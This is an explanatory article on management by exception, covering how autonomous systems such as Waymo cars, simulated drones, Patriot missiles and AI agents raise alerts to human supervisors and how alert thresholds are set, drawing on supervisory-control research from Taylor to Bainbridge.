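# Management by exception: when an autonomous system should interrupt its human supervisor, and how much it should show

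## What is management by exception?

In management by exception, an autonomous system handles routine cases without asking, and a person, whom engineers call the operator or supervisor, steps in only when the system flags a case or when the person chooses to. The phrase comes from business, where it describes how a manager deals with subordinates. Since the 1970s engineers have applied the idea to factories, power plants and aircraft, and more recently to driverless cars and AI agents that write and run code. The usual alternative is management by consent, in which the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it.

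Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, supervises its cars by exception. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 people on duty worldwide at any given time to assist them. The cars were then giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly 43 vehicles per operator on duty, and about 34 rides for every hour an operator is on duty. The fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles in November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

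These operators respond to requests for help rather than watching the cars. Waymo explained the procedure in a letter to a US senator, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies. When a car's driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a free operator certified for that type of problem. The operator looks at the scene and sends back information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle, which the software can use or reject. The operator then returns to a common pool, and the next request may come from a different car. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. Tesla's operators also wait on a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them.

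The car's request is an alert, which is any signal meant to draw the operator's attention. People in control rooms, cockpits and hospitals usually call this an alarm. The threshold is the level of evidence or risk at which the system raises an alert. The request is also an escalation because it passes a decision to a person, as is any later hand-over from that person to someone with more authority. The fallback is what the system does when nobody answers in time. For example, a Waymo car that loses its link to the operators looks for a safe place to pull over.

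### From the manager's desk to the control room

In *Shop Management*, first published in 1903, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) described what he called the "exception principle". He described the manager of a large business who believes he must initial every item in "an ocean of letters and reports" and thinks this keeps him in touch with the business. Taylor thought this was a sad sight. He wanted the manager to receive only condensed reports that compared results with past averages or standards, and he wanted an assistant to review even those first and point out the exceptions. The manager could then understand the state of the business in a few minutes and use the time saved to consider broader policy and study "the character and fitness of the important men under him".

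Later versions of this scheme tend to omit two of its features. First, Taylor's manager received a summary of every part of the business, with the exceptions marked, so he never had to assume that no report meant good news. Second, the assistant marked especially good results as well as especially bad ones.

The machine version, called supervisory control, arrived in the 1970s. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define it. In such a system, a computer controls a process from moment to moment through its own sensors and actuators, while a person sets the starting conditions, monitors the process and adjusts it from time to time. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compared the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. Their report came out of a workshop of nine experts, who called themselves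 and their colleagues neophytes at the science of designing these systems. Industry and government were adopting the systems whether or not that science was ready.

A 1999 article on air traffic control, *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, connects the two histories. Dekker and Woods point out that the computer took over the job of Taylor's assistant, going through all the data and passing on what stands out. They quote the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener, who by 1988 was stating the principle more starkly than Taylor had. Wiener wrote that while things go according to plan, managers should be left alone and not sent messages about normal conditions. Under that rule, silence does mean that all is well, and the operator's safety depends on whether the filter works.

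In the 1990s the NASA researcher Charles Billings distinguished two ways for pilots to manage an aircraft's automation. Under management by consent, the automation may not act until the pilot agrees, whereas under management by exception it may act unless the pilot objects.

### Ten levels of automation

A machine can do none of a task, all of it, or something in between. The best-known scale of these arrangements goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table below paraphrases the scale's ten levels in the form that Dekker and Woods reproduce, and the right-hand column sorts them into consent and exception.

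| Level | What the system does | Kind of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does all the work | None needed |
| 2 | Lists every available action | Advice |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Recommends one action | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Exception with a veto window |
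| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Exception with a report afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person only on request | Exception with a report afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the person if the system selects the case for a report | Exception with a report afterwards |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | No supervision |

The important step is from level 5 to level 6, because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is busy, asleep or out of the room, the system takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Requiring consent means the operator must answer every request, which can lead to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many routine ones. A veto window removes the need for routine answers, but it protects against a bad action only if the operator notices the proposal and understands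 it before the time runs out.

At level 7, the operator receives a complete record after the system has acted. At level 8, the operator decides when to look. Level 9 is the closest to Wiener's principle. It is also the level at which a fault in how the system selects cases can hide its other faults, because the operator never hears about the cases it does not select.

Real designs seldom use only one level. A Waymo car makes nearly all its driving decisions without telling anyone. When its software asks for a path around an obstacle, the human proposes one and the car can reject it, which reverses the roles in level 6. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey's office, an operator may take direct control of a Tesla robotaxi for a short distance, at no more than 10 miles per hour, after every other kind of help has failed.

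Dekker and Woods point out that the scale ranks how much authority the person holds but gives no guidance on when the person should step in or step back again. Under management by exception, that depends on what counts as an exception.

### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods use "anomaly" to mean behaviour of the process itself that departs from what is standard or expected, and "exception" to mean a judgement about how well someone or something is dealing with the situation. An exception exists when those in charge are not handling the case well, or may soon be unable to. Writers on supervisory control had blurred the two. The difference matters because the operator of a largely autonomous system has delegated the handling of ordinary anomalies and is needed only for exceptions.

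Plans made in the 1990s for the future of air traffic control show how an anomaly differs from an exception. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other would be an anomaly. But if both crews had seen the conflict and one was already turning away, it would not be an exception, and a controller who stepped in would add work and perhaps confusion. An exception can also arise while every measurement is still in its usual range. For example, if two crews intend to descend to the same altitude at the same crossing point and neither knows the other's plan, that is an exception because the present arrangement is about to fail.

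A computer can detect the first situation by comparing a measured or predicted distance with a limit. Detecting the second is much harder, because the computer would need to know what the crews intend and whether their plans fit together. Most automatic alerts therefore signal anomalies, and designers hope that the anomalies they pick will coincide with the exceptions.

Operators can also see an anomaly without seeing how the automation is handling it. Dekker and Woods cite the 1976 Hoogovens report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the automatic controls were doing. When something went wrong, they could not tell whether the controls were already compensating or whether a manual correction would interfere. They frequently did nothing, and the problem got worse. Deciding when to step in was also a recurring difficulty for the air traffic controllers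 in Dekker and Woods's own experiment.

The field studies that Dekker and Woods draw on found that effective supervisors check on the process and on how others are managing it without waiting for a flag, whereas textbook accounts of management by exception describe a supervisor who waits for reports. Waymo's arrangement does not allow such checks, since its operators answer requests and do not monitor cars. While a problem is developing, a person's involvement therefore depends on the car's software recognising the problem.

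### Errors, awareness and fallbacks

Any rule for raising alerts can produce false alerts, which flag cases that needed no attention, and misses, which are cases that needed attention but that the system did not flag. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet in November 2026 after some of its cars entered closed freeway lanes. If a car's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one and so sends no request to an operator, that is a miss, and no operator is involved.

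By the same definitions, most of Waymo's requests are false alerts. Waymo told Senator Markey's office in a letter that its software asks for context even when it could proceed with confidence, and resolves the vast majority of its requests before an operator answers. Waymo considers this useful redundancy, which is reasonable when a request takes a few seconds of one person's time, but a false alert can do much more harm in a cockpit or an intensive care ward.

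The base rate is the share of all cases that need attention. If one case in a thousand needs a person, the base rate is 0.1 per cent, and even a good detector will produce many false alerts for each real one. Outsiders cannot work out the base rate for driverless cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies were asked how often their cars get human help and all seven refused to say.

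Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator is out of the loop when they have lost this awareness, or the skill to do the job by hand, because the system does the work. This is the long-standing worry about the upper levels of Sheridan's scale. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) recounts that researchers became interested in the intermediate levels partly because they hoped that a person who still did part of the task would be more ready to take it over.

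A fallback has to work without the operator, which can be hard to guarantee. Driverless car companies call theirs a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over to the side of the road. Senator Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can get off the road safely without the guidance it has just failed to obtain. The objection is strongest when the original problem was that the software could not find a safe path. In other cases, such as a dropped connection on a clear street, stopping is sensible.

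### The designer's four choices

The designer of such a system has to decide what to flag, when to interrupt, how much to show and who answers. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster (2026) gives much the same list for AI agents. He argues that once many agents run continuously, a supervisor's main task shifts from giving commands to allocating limited attention.

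Deciding what to flag means choosing which signs of trouble to monitor and the threshold at which they trigger an alert. A lower threshold causes more false alerts and a higher one causes more missed problems, so only a better detector can reduce both. The best threshold depends on how often trouble occurs and how much harm each kind of error does.

When to interrupt is a separate decision, because a system can detect a problem and report it later. An immediate alert may interrupt more urgent work, but a delayed one leaves less time to act. Foster describes the choice for an AI agent as weighing the delay and the demand on the supervisor's attention against the risk that the agent will do something irreversible if it continues alone.

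People have disagreed about how much to show since Taylor proposed condensed reports. An operator who sees everything has too much to read, like Taylor's manager with his ocean of letters, while one who sees a single line of text may not be able to judge whether the system is handling its task. One common compromise, called details on demand, is to show a summary first and let operators open the underlying data if they want it.

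Deciding who answers means setting the number of operators, their training and authority, and how a hard case reaches someone senior. At Waymo, simpler requests go to a general pool, about half of it in the Philippines, while collisions and dealings with the police go to a more experienced team in the United States. The choice matters because a person's answer can be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an operator had given the car incorrect information. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but in that case it followed the operator's.

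## How well do people supervise when they step in only for exceptions?

Airline pilots would generally rather approve an automated action in advance than have to stop one. Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 of them about cockpit automation and found a strong preference for approving actions first, which is called management by consent. The survey was published in 1998 and is described in Reynolds's *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management* (2009). The pilots' main reason was that they wanted to stay in control. They were more willing to accept management by exception when time was short, they had a lot to do, or the task was not critical.

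Nearly four in five of the pilots surveyed said automation had surprised them at some time. Many also said overriding it was too easy or too difficult. That matters more under management by exception, where an override is the only way to stop an action the pilot disagrees with. But a survey can only record what pilots want, not how well they perform under either arrangement. Researchers have mostly used simulated drones to study performance.

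### Consent and exception in drone simulators

Armed forces want fewer people to supervise more drones, so several studies have compared management by consent with management by exception. In an early one, published in 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper asked participants to supervise up to four simulated drones, and varied both the level of automation and the accuracy of its advice. According to Reynolds, management by consent led to more efficient missions and better situation awareness than management by exception.

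Accounts conflict about a follow-up study that Ruff and other colleagues presented in 2004. Reynolds writes that management by exception produced a higher workload and worse performance than management by consent. Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the study found no difference.

Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment seemed to reverse the 2002 result. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones that had to destroy a list of targets on a tight schedule. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator changed the plans when new targets or threats appeared, and answered questions sent by text message.

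The operator's display had four versions, each used by three people. The simplest listed the schedule in a table, and the next showed it as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings about periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded, and suggested which deadlines to move. With all three, the operator armed and fired every weapon by hand. In the fourth, which used management by exception, the computer armed and fired the weapons. Before each action, it displayed a box with a countdown of up to 30 seconds, during which the operator could veto the action.

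*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the full results. Every participant completed an easier session with 7 unexpected events and a harder one with 13. The four groups' scores did not differ significantly in the easier session. In the harder session, the exception group did significantly better than the group that received overload warnings, but not significantly better than the other two.

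The exception group's drones also spent the least time waiting for a person's attention. In every group, drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. This accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Operators whose drones waited longest for this reason had much lower scores. A related paper, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimates that even under management by exception, this kind of delay cuts the number of drones one person can handle by 36 per cent.

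Most worryingly, operators let their drones destroy eight targets that commanders had cancelled, seven of them in the harder session. A text message and a sound had alerted operators to the cancellations. The exception group and the group with the simple table made more of these errors than the other two groups. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the exception group had become complacent and let the computer fire without checking its actions against the latest orders. They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, though it may suit reconnaissance.

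Their advice is sensible, but the experiment gives it little support. The difference in errors between the groups was far from statistically significant. The operators with the simple table fired every weapon themselves and still attacked cancelled targets, so trusting a computer to fire cannot explain their mistakes. Being too busy to read or remember the message could explain the errors in both groups. The experiment does show that an average can hide a rare disaster, because the exception group did well overall even though the scoring system deducted points for attacking a cancelled target.

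Management by exception also freed less of the operators' attention than its designers expected. Mitchell and colleagues measured spare attention by timing the operators' answers to the text messages. Averaged over both sessions, the exception group had no more spare attention than the group with the simple table. The researchers suggest that the exception group needed extra mental effort to follow what the computer was doing. Possibly because of this effort, they understood the current situation better than the other groups, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next.

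Reynolds ran a more direct comparison, in which 24 university students used both arrangements. Eight were training as pilots, eight were training as air traffic controllers, and eight were studying human factors, the science of designing systems for people. On each mission, a single simulated drone took 15 images of vehicles on the ground. Software marked the vehicles it classified as threats and was right 80 per cent of the time. Under management by consent, the participant had to accept or reject every result. Under management by exception, the software went ahead after 15 seconds unless the participant acted first or pressed a button for more time.

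The two arrangements produced nearly identical results. Participants handled 95.5 per cent of images correctly under consent and 95.6 per cent under exception, taking 3.5 and 3.7 seconds per image. Workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly either. The results were similar because participants in practice worked by consent on both missions. They took less than four seconds to decide and the timer allowed 15, so no one let it run out more than once.

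Although the study was small, Reynolds's figures leave room for a difference in accuracy of only about two percentage points in either direction. The participants had a reason to stay alert, since the best performer won $100, and they said the tasks were too simple. A tired operator at the end of a long shift might let the timer run out far more often.

Reynolds used the same simulator and 80 per cent reliability as Wasson's thesis, *The Effect of Level of Automation and Operator-to-Vehicle Ratio* (2005), which also varied the number of drones per operator. By Reynolds's account, Wasson's participants were 89 per cent accurate under consent and 88 per cent under exception on matching missions. They took longer over each image under exception, at 6.0 seconds instead of 4.6, which Reynolds attributes to people waiting for the timer. *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies* (Liu,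 Wasson and Vincenzi, 2009) describes nearly the same question and design as the thesis. The two may well describe a single experiment, so it would be unwise to count them as independent results.

Management by exception looks much better in an experiment on avoiding collisions. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern asked six licensed pilots to fly a simulated drone through the busy airspace around Los Angeles. When another aircraft came too close, a warning system instructed the pilot to climb or descend. Under management by exception, the computer proposed the new altitude and carried out the change after five seconds unless the pilot rejected it.

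Pilots took an average of 3.5 seconds to respond under management by exception, 10.8 seconds when they had to edit the route by hand, and 12.2 seconds with a control meant to be a shortcut. They complied with 90 per cent of the instructions under management by exception, 74 per cent when editing by hand, and 64 per cent with the shortcut.

This was an easy test for management by exception. The timer capped the response time at five seconds, and the proposed change always matched the warning system's instruction. Kenny and Fern also had no consent condition, so a single "accept" button with no timer might have worked just as well. The experiment still shows why a designer might want a timer, since pilots of ordinary aircraft have five seconds to respond to these warnings and a drone's satellite link can add up to two seconds of delay.

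| Experiment | People | Drones each | What the automation did | Time to object | Result for exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 | 4 | Armed and fired weapons according to fixed rules | Up to 30 seconds | Good scores, but some attacks on cancelled targets |
| Reynolds | 24 | 1 | Marked threats in images, with 80 per cent reliability | 15 seconds | No significant difference from consent |
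| Kenny and Fern | 6 | 1 | Proposed altitude changes that always matched the warning | 5 seconds | Faster and more compliant than manual control |

### Why the experiments disagree

Cummings and Mitchell contrast their result with that of Ruff and colleagues, whose participants did best under consent, but nobody in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment worked by consent. Mitchell and colleagues say they left out level 5 of Sheridan's scale, the consent level, because they considered it similar to the levels on either side. Cummings and Mitchell compare Ruff's consent condition with their own group that received overload warnings, whose operators had to carry out every action themselves.

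That group did badly because the warnings drew operators' attention to problems far in the future, and they responded by asking commanders to postpone deadlines. Some kept asking until the last moment, when they had almost no chance of approval, and neglected their other drones in the meantime. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of a distracting display than about whether requiring consent works better than allowing a veto.

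Another reason for the disagreement is how long the timer runs compared with the time a person needs to decide. If people can decide in four seconds, a 15-second timer makes no difference. If they need 11 seconds and have only five, the automation acts whenever they hesitate, so performance depends on how good the automation is. Kenny and Fern's automation always proposed the right manoeuvre. Cummings and Mitchell's computer fired according to fixed rules, and the operator had to notice when the orders had changed.

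The experiments are also small. With three people in each of Cummings and Mitchell's groups, one unusually good or bad operator could change the ranking. The results support management by exception for routine actions that the automation nearly always gets right and where delay is harmful, but they provide no good evidence that it helps people catch the rare wrong action.

### The aircraft with no radio

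The display showed the drone operators which action they had to judge, but a supervisor often has to work out whether there is an exception at all. Dekker and Woods studied this problem using the 1990s plans to let flight crews choose their own routes.

They invited four working controllers, with nearly 14 years' experience on average, to their laboratory. The controllers were joined by an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows an airline's flights from the ground. To prepare, all six read invented pages from future handbooks. They then gathered around a static picture of a radar screen and took over the traffic as if from a colleague going off duty.

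The picture showed two streams of traffic crossing. One aircraft began to transmit the code for a radio failure. It had just started to climb, its altitude reports had stopped, and its collision-avoidance equipment might also have failed. Its flight plan ended at its home base, where the airline had maintenance facilities. The crew might continue there or land at the nearest suitable airport, and nobody could ask them which.

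The group first tried to work out where the aircraft was going. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant said it could have reached 37,000 by then. The controllers disagreed about its likely route, and the pilot doubted that most crews would do what the others expected. One controller suggested asking the airline whether its engine data showed a climb. Another replied that this would take a lot of coordination.

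They then considered what to do, starting with the strongest measure. One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming rush-hour traffic and keeping the aircraft five miles apart. Others objected that taking over so many aircraft at once would be "a mad scramble", and that the spacing might be twice what was necessary. The next idea was to leave the crews in charge but make them announce every manoeuvre. A controller already dealing with an emergency would then have to listen to many more messages.

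Taking over only the leading aircraft seemed more manageable. But the controller would not know what the aircraft behind them intended to do, and controlling some aircraft but not others might bring some of them closer together. Warning all the crews would also help little, because nobody could tell them where the silent aircraft was going. One controller asked whether they had to do anything. Another observed that the incoming crews could see the aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays.

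Dekker and Woods concluded that the controllers faced three choices: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take from each crew. The controllers agreed on none of them. One reason is that each choice limits the others. A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so has to include many of them. That creates work for the controller, reduces the flow of traffic and annoys crews who see no reason for it. A controller who waits until it is clear who is in danger has time to deal with only a few aircraft, and those will need detailed orders.

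Dekker and Woods call this a double bind, because an early intervention is hard to justify and a late one is hard to carry out. They also doubt that controllers would learn from experience when to step in. After a close call, a controller is likely to step in earlier. If nothing then goes wrong, no one can tell whether the intervention prevented an accident or was unnecessary, and the controller may gradually wait longer again until the next close call.

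The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because it comes mainly from six people discussing one incident. Dekker and Woods report that other incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, showed the same links between the three choices. However, they designed the incidents to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often a controller would face such a dilemma. The disagreement among the six people also doesn't show that a single controller would fail to decide. Dekker and Woods argue that training and experience could not remove the double bind, but the study could not test that claim because its participants had only just learned the new rules.

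The participants also had no time limit, because the researchers wanted to hear as many ideas as possible. Time pressure would have made it harder to gather evidence, but it might have forced the group to settle for an imperfect plan, as controllers presumably do in real emergencies.

### Reporting difficulty before failure

Dekker and Woods argue that having a computer detect the conflict and raise an alarm only shifts the dilemma to the computer, since somebody still has to decide how early the alarm should sound. It also leaves the system with just two modes, because the person takes over everything from the automation when the alarm sounds.

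One recommendation is that the automation show the supervisor how much it is correcting to stay on target. For example, an autopilot may need more and more force on the controls to hold an aircraft level. If it shows this as it happens, the pilot can look for the cause while the aircraft is still stable. If it gives no sign until it reaches its limit, the pilot takes over an aircraft that is already hard to fly, without knowing why.

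Dekker and Woods also want displays that show what could happen next, and milder ways to intervene. In one of their studies, controllers found it easier to tell all aircraft to avoid an area than to give each one a new route. An option like this eases the double bind, because intervening early does less harm if it takes little authority away from the crews.

These recommendations draw on research in air traffic control and other fields, but the experiment with the silent aircraft did not test them. They also depend on the automation being able to measure how much difficulty it is having. An autopilot can measure the force it is applying, but image-recognition software that confidently mistakes a lorry for a tank would register no increase in difficulty.

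### Why it is hard to take over late

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why a late takeover is so difficult. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, so the operator, who supposedly has less to do, keeps an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks.

A supervisor who steps in only for exceptions needs time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behaviour. This let them build up predictions and decisions to use later, which they could not get from a glance at the current readings. An operator who has to take over suddenly has not had this time, so any quick action will rest on very little information.

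Operators who mostly monitor also lose skill, because control skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. After months of monitoring, a former expert may perform like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. This loss matters because people usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

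Knowledge of how the process works fades too. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on people who had learned by running the same processes by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. She thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge by using it.

Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. For example, a controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak will hold the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual changes and to fail obviously. Like Dekker and Woods's proposal, this would show how much the automation is compensating before it reaches its limit. Bainbridge did not think that watching more carefully was a realistic alternative, because even highly motivated people cannot concentrate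 for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

Her solutions depend on how quickly the process can go wrong. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely run for several minutes, an operator has time to investigate. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. Where that is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, she argued that nobody should build the system.

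To prepare operators for the cases they must still handle, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs help, may require the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and industrial experience. Endsley and Kiris tested part of its argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people an automated adviser for a navigation task and then made the adviser fail. People who had lost situation awareness while the adviser was working took longer to make decisions without it. The loss was smaller when people had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that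 people had been passively receiving answers instead of working them out themselves.

This seems to conflict with the drone experiment in which the exception group had the best understanding of the current situation. The results probably differ because the drone operators still had work to do. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, the computer took over only the arming and firing, and the operators kept changing routes and responding to new orders throughout the session. They had more time to look at the display and still needed to look at it for their work, whereas an operator with no remaining task has the time but no reason to look.

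None of these drone experiments could measure the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared, because their sessions lasted an hour or less. That is long enough for people to lose track of a situation but far too short for their skills to fade. The results may therefore make management by exception look safer than it would be after a year of quiet shifts.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot missile system shows what can happen when an operator has only a short time to stop a weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Mitchell and colleagues write that crews often ran the system in modes equivalent to level 6 on Sheridan's scale, in which the system acts automatically unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

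In *The Human Side of Automation*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain that the army automated Patriot because incoming missiles had become too fast for people to handle without automated help. In both the 1991 and 2003 wars, Patriot successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. But it also engaged an "unacceptable number" of friendly targets, particularly in 2003. Hawley and colleagues attribute these to misclassified tracks, meaning that the system had wrongly identified objects on its radar.

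A veto offers little protection when the computer misidentifies a target. The operator has only seconds to doubt the identification, find evidence against it and stop the launch, and the army installed the system because people were too slow. Delay is also dangerous, because if the identification is correct, an enemy missile could hit the people the operator is there to protect.

The case also shows a gap in the earlier studies' advice. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey accepted management by exception more readily when time was short and when the stakes were low. In missile defence, time is very short but the stakes are very high, so the time pressure favours exception while the stakes favour consent. By Bainbridge's standard, a process this fast needs an automatic response reliable enough to work without a person's help, and Patriot did not identify aircraft that reliably.

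Hawley and colleagues conclude that supervising such a system is a different job from operating one, and that nobody yet understood supervision well enough to know how to support it or train people for it. Bainbridge had described their two main concerns, loss of situation awareness and decay of skill, 22 years earlier. A longer veto window would have given a crew more time to think, but it would have helped only if the crew also had an independent way to identify the aircraft.

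## Where should the threshold for an alert be set?

An operator can stop a harmful action only if the system draws attention to it, so a designer has to decide how likely harm must be before the system raises an alert. Designers usually start by comparing how bad a false alert would be with how bad a miss would be.

### The cost rule

Suppose a monitor estimates that an action has a probability p of causing harm. A false alert costs F, mostly in the operator's time, and a miss costs M. To keep the sums simple, assume that correct responses cost nothing. An alert is wasted if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Raising no alert has an expected cost of p × M. Alerting is therefore cheaper when

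p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version that also allows for the costs and benefits of correct responses.

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is a 1/501 chance of harm, or about 0.2 per cent. The system should then interrupt the operator even over an action that is 99.7 per cent likely to be harmless. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. Somebody has to choose the ratio by judging how bad a miss would be, often with little evidence if that kind of disaster has never happened.

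The threshold should also vary with what is at stake. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card purchase. Refusing an honest customer annoys them, which costs the bank $20, while refusing a thief is worth $20. Approving an honest purchase earns the bank 2 per cent of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15 per cent, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4 per cent. By the same reasoning, the level of suspicion that triggers an alert should be much lower when an AI agent is about to delete a customer database than when it is about to rename a file.

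### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. It therefore raises an average of 509 alerts a day, 9.5 for harmful actions and 499.5 for harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of alerts are correct.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) described this problem in cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Engineers could already build sensitive warning systems that gave few false alarms per hour of harmless driving, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings would precede one.

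By the cost rule, the detector is still well worth having. If a false alert costs 1 and a miss costs 500, ignoring all 10,000 actions would cost 5,000 a day, and checking every one would cost 9,990. Checking only the flagged actions would cost about 750, including 250 because the detector misses one harmful action every two days.

At 509 alerts a day, an operator would get about one every three minutes, day and night. *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering* (Naghoosi, 2011) reproduces the alarm rates from an industrial standard for control rooms, in which 150 alarms a day per operator is very likely to be acceptable and 300 is the most a person can manage. The cost rule would therefore produce more alerts than one person could answer, because it has no term for the operator's capacity.

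For half its alerts to be correct while it still catches 95 per cent of harmful actions, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Changing the threshold can't achieve this, so the designer would need a better detector.

Some designers start from the number of alarms that operators can accept and work backwards to a threshold. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial plants, considers a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent then means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1 per cent means about three. A rate that sounds low can be useless if the detector decides often enough. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) covers software that checks an AI model's text for invented content after every token (a word or part of one).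 At that frequency, a 1 per cent rate means a false alarm every 100 tokens, or roughly every paragraph.

### Waiting for more evidence

In the calculations so far, the system judges each action once. Often it can wait and look again, which makes the judgement more accurate but leaves less time to act. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this trade-off for collision warnings. An early warning gives the driver more time to brake but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the hazard has since gone away. Dekker and Woods thought designers who fix a threshold in advance typically set it too early or too late.

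*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) includes the timing of an alert in the cost calculation. One of its examples is UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. Some people keep receiving benefits after finding a job they don't report, and the agency rarely recovers the money. Investigating a case takes staff time, but the longer the agency waits, the more it has already paid out.

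In a simplified version of their model, an intervention causes a loss A and can still prevent a fraction E of the harm M. If p is the probability of harm, intervening is worthwhile when p × E × M is greater than A, so the threshold for p is A / (E × M). If the harm is 500 times the loss from intervening, the threshold is 0.2 per cent while all the harm is still preventable, 0.4 per cent when half is, and 2 per cent when only a tenth is. The threshold rises over time because less of the harm can still be prevented. A car crash is different because braking can prevent nearly all the harm until shortly before impact and almost none after that, so a warning system for cars has a deadline beyond which it is pointless to wait for more evidence.

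Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested their methods on records of real business processes. Letting the threshold change as a case progressed reduced the total cost. Delaying an alert after the predicted risk first crossed the threshold also reduced it, because some crossings were temporary fluctuations in the predictions.

Holding an alert back in this way is called a persistence delay, and hospitals have tried it too. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a review, reports that a 14-second delay in an intensive care unit cut false alarms by half, and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67 per cent. Another study in the review recorded 316,688 alarms from 6,701 trauma patients, or about 47 each, and a five-second delay would have removed 49 per cent of them. The figures suggest that many hospital alarms come from brief disturbances,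 such as a patient moving. They cover only the number of alarms removed, so they don't show whether delaying alarms would have harmed anyone.

A related problem is chattering, in which a reading hovers around the limit and the alarm keeps switching on and off. Engineers reduce it with hysteresis, using one limit to start the alarm and another to clear it. For example, an alarm that starts when a flow rises above 100 litres a minute might clear only when the flow falls below 95. Naghoosi lists the gaps between the two limits that industry guidelines recommend, which range from 1 per cent for temperature to 5 per cent for flow and tank level. The guidelines also recommend delays of 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for temperature and level.

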